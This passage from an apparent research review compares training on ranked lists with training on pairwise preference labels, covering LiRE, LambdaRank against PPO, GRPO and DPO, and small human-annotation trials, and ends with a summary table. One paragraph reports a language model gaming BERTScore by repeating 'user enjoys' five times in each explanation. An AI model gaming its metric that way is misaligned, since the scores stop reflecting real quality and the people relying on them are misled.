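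LiRE also remained effective when the researchers reversed some of the script's answers at random. On the lever task, it did better with 30 percent of answers reversed than independent pairs with the same formula did with none reversed. Human errors may be harder to handle than random ones, because they tend to affect the same kinds of clip. Each question in LiRE depends on the previous answer, so annotators can't work on the same list at the same time, though they can work on separate lists.

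Choi, Jung and colleagues got better results in most cases by splitting their ranked lists into pairs than by using a Plackett–Luce loss on the whole lists. Their experiment therefore supports collecting rankings, but gives no reason to train on whole rankings rather than pairs.

### One arm with many more labels

When ranking does better, the reason can be that it uses more of the available labels. In *Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection*, Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani (2026) trained models to choose one of 40 ready-made explanations of why a user might like a local business. Each training explanation already had a score from BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference text.

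LambdaRank scored highest: the explanations it chose had an average BERTScore of 0.500, compared with 0.470 for GRPO and 0.458 for PPO. LambdaRank is a search-ranking method that, like LiPO-λ, weights pairs by their effect on the ranking score. It learned from all the scores in every group, about 130,000 in total. The reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO chose one explanation at a time and learned from the result, although GRPO also used the group's mean and spread.

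Unused labels seem to explain only part of the gap, although Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani attribute all of it to them. In another experiment, they trained the PPO arm's neural network to imitate LambdaRank's scores for every explanation, which gave it indirect access to all the labels. The network reached 0.482, closing a little over half of the gap between PPO and LambdaRank.

The rest may come from the type of model. LambdaRank used decision trees that apply the same rules to every explanation. The neural network took all 40 explanations as input at once and had a separate output for each position, so it had to learn what makes a good explanation separately for each position. PPO's reward also included a small component unrelated to BERTScore.

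DPO scored 0.475, but the paper describes its training in two ways. According to the methods section, DPO learned from up to 80 pairs per group, but according to the discussion, it learned from one explanation at a time, like PPO. If it used 80 pairs, a lack of labels is unlikely to explain why it did worse than LambdaRank.

BERTScore is also easy to exploit. When the researchers used it to train a language model to write explanations, the model learned to repeat the phrase "user enjoys" five times in each one. A good score in this study therefore doesn't mean people would find the explanation convincing.

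### Labels from people

In all the results so far, the labels came from reward models, language models, scripts or automatic measures. Choi, Jung and colleagues also ran a small test with human judgement, in which one of them answered 200 comparisons for each method on a button-pressing task. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the robot succeeded 38 percent of the time after learning from independent pairs and 78 percent after learning from ranked lists. With LiRE's formula, the rates were 43 and 91 percent.

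These gains are large, but they come from one task and one annotator, who helped develop the method. The test also counted comparisons instead of minutes. LiRE shows the same clip several times in a row, which might make each answer quicker, but the close comparisons near the end of each search might take longer.

In two other trials, people chose the better of two groups without ranking the items in either, so the results concern the value of grouping. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, experts compared clusters of robot clips, but the 69 percent gain in final reward that the paper highlights comes from a separate simulation. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) reports that, in a human evaluation, comparing groups of robot trajectories was 17.8 percent more effective than comparing pairs.

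Human rankings of language model responses exist, including those used to train InstructGPT and the OpenAssistant rankings that Liu and colleagues used to compare loss functions. But no published trial appears to have compared language models trained on human rankings of some groups of responses with models trained on simpler labels that people gave to other groups in the same amount of time.

### The comparisons side by side

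| Study | Held equal | Varied | Source of labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Feng, labels on five responses | Responses, rankings, loss | Number of ranked places | Reward model | Raw win rates of 51.2 (best-only), 53.0 (top-2) and 51.1 (full ranking) |
| Tang and Feng, pair or group | Prompts, loss | Label and number of responses | Reward model | Group ahead on AlpacaEval before length adjustment; pair ahead on Arena-Hard with GPT-5-mini |
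| Haldar and colleagues | Rankings, training steps | Loss | Reward model | Rank correlation of 0.100 for DPO, 0.113 for Plackett–Luce and 0.165 for the best f-RPO version in the smallest model |
| Katkuri and colleagues, whole or split rankings | Ranking method, number of judgements | Loss | Vision-language model | No significant difference, but only very large ones were detectable |
| Katkuri and colleagues, pairs or rankings | Number of judgements | Label and number of images | Vision-language model | Average success of 53 to 55 percent for pairs and 45 to 60 percent for rankings |
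| Choi, Jung and colleagues | Number of comparisons, reward formula | Independent pairs or sorted lists | Script, plus one researcher | Lists better by 12 or 23 points on average, depending on the formula |
| Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani | Explanations, available labels | Labels used, type of model, training target | Automatic text similarity | 0.500 for LambdaRank and 0.458 to 0.475 for PPO, GRPO and DPO |
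| *Interactive Groupwise Comparison* | Annotator time | Pairs or clusters | Ten experts | 87 percent more preferences, but no significant gain in the trained robots |
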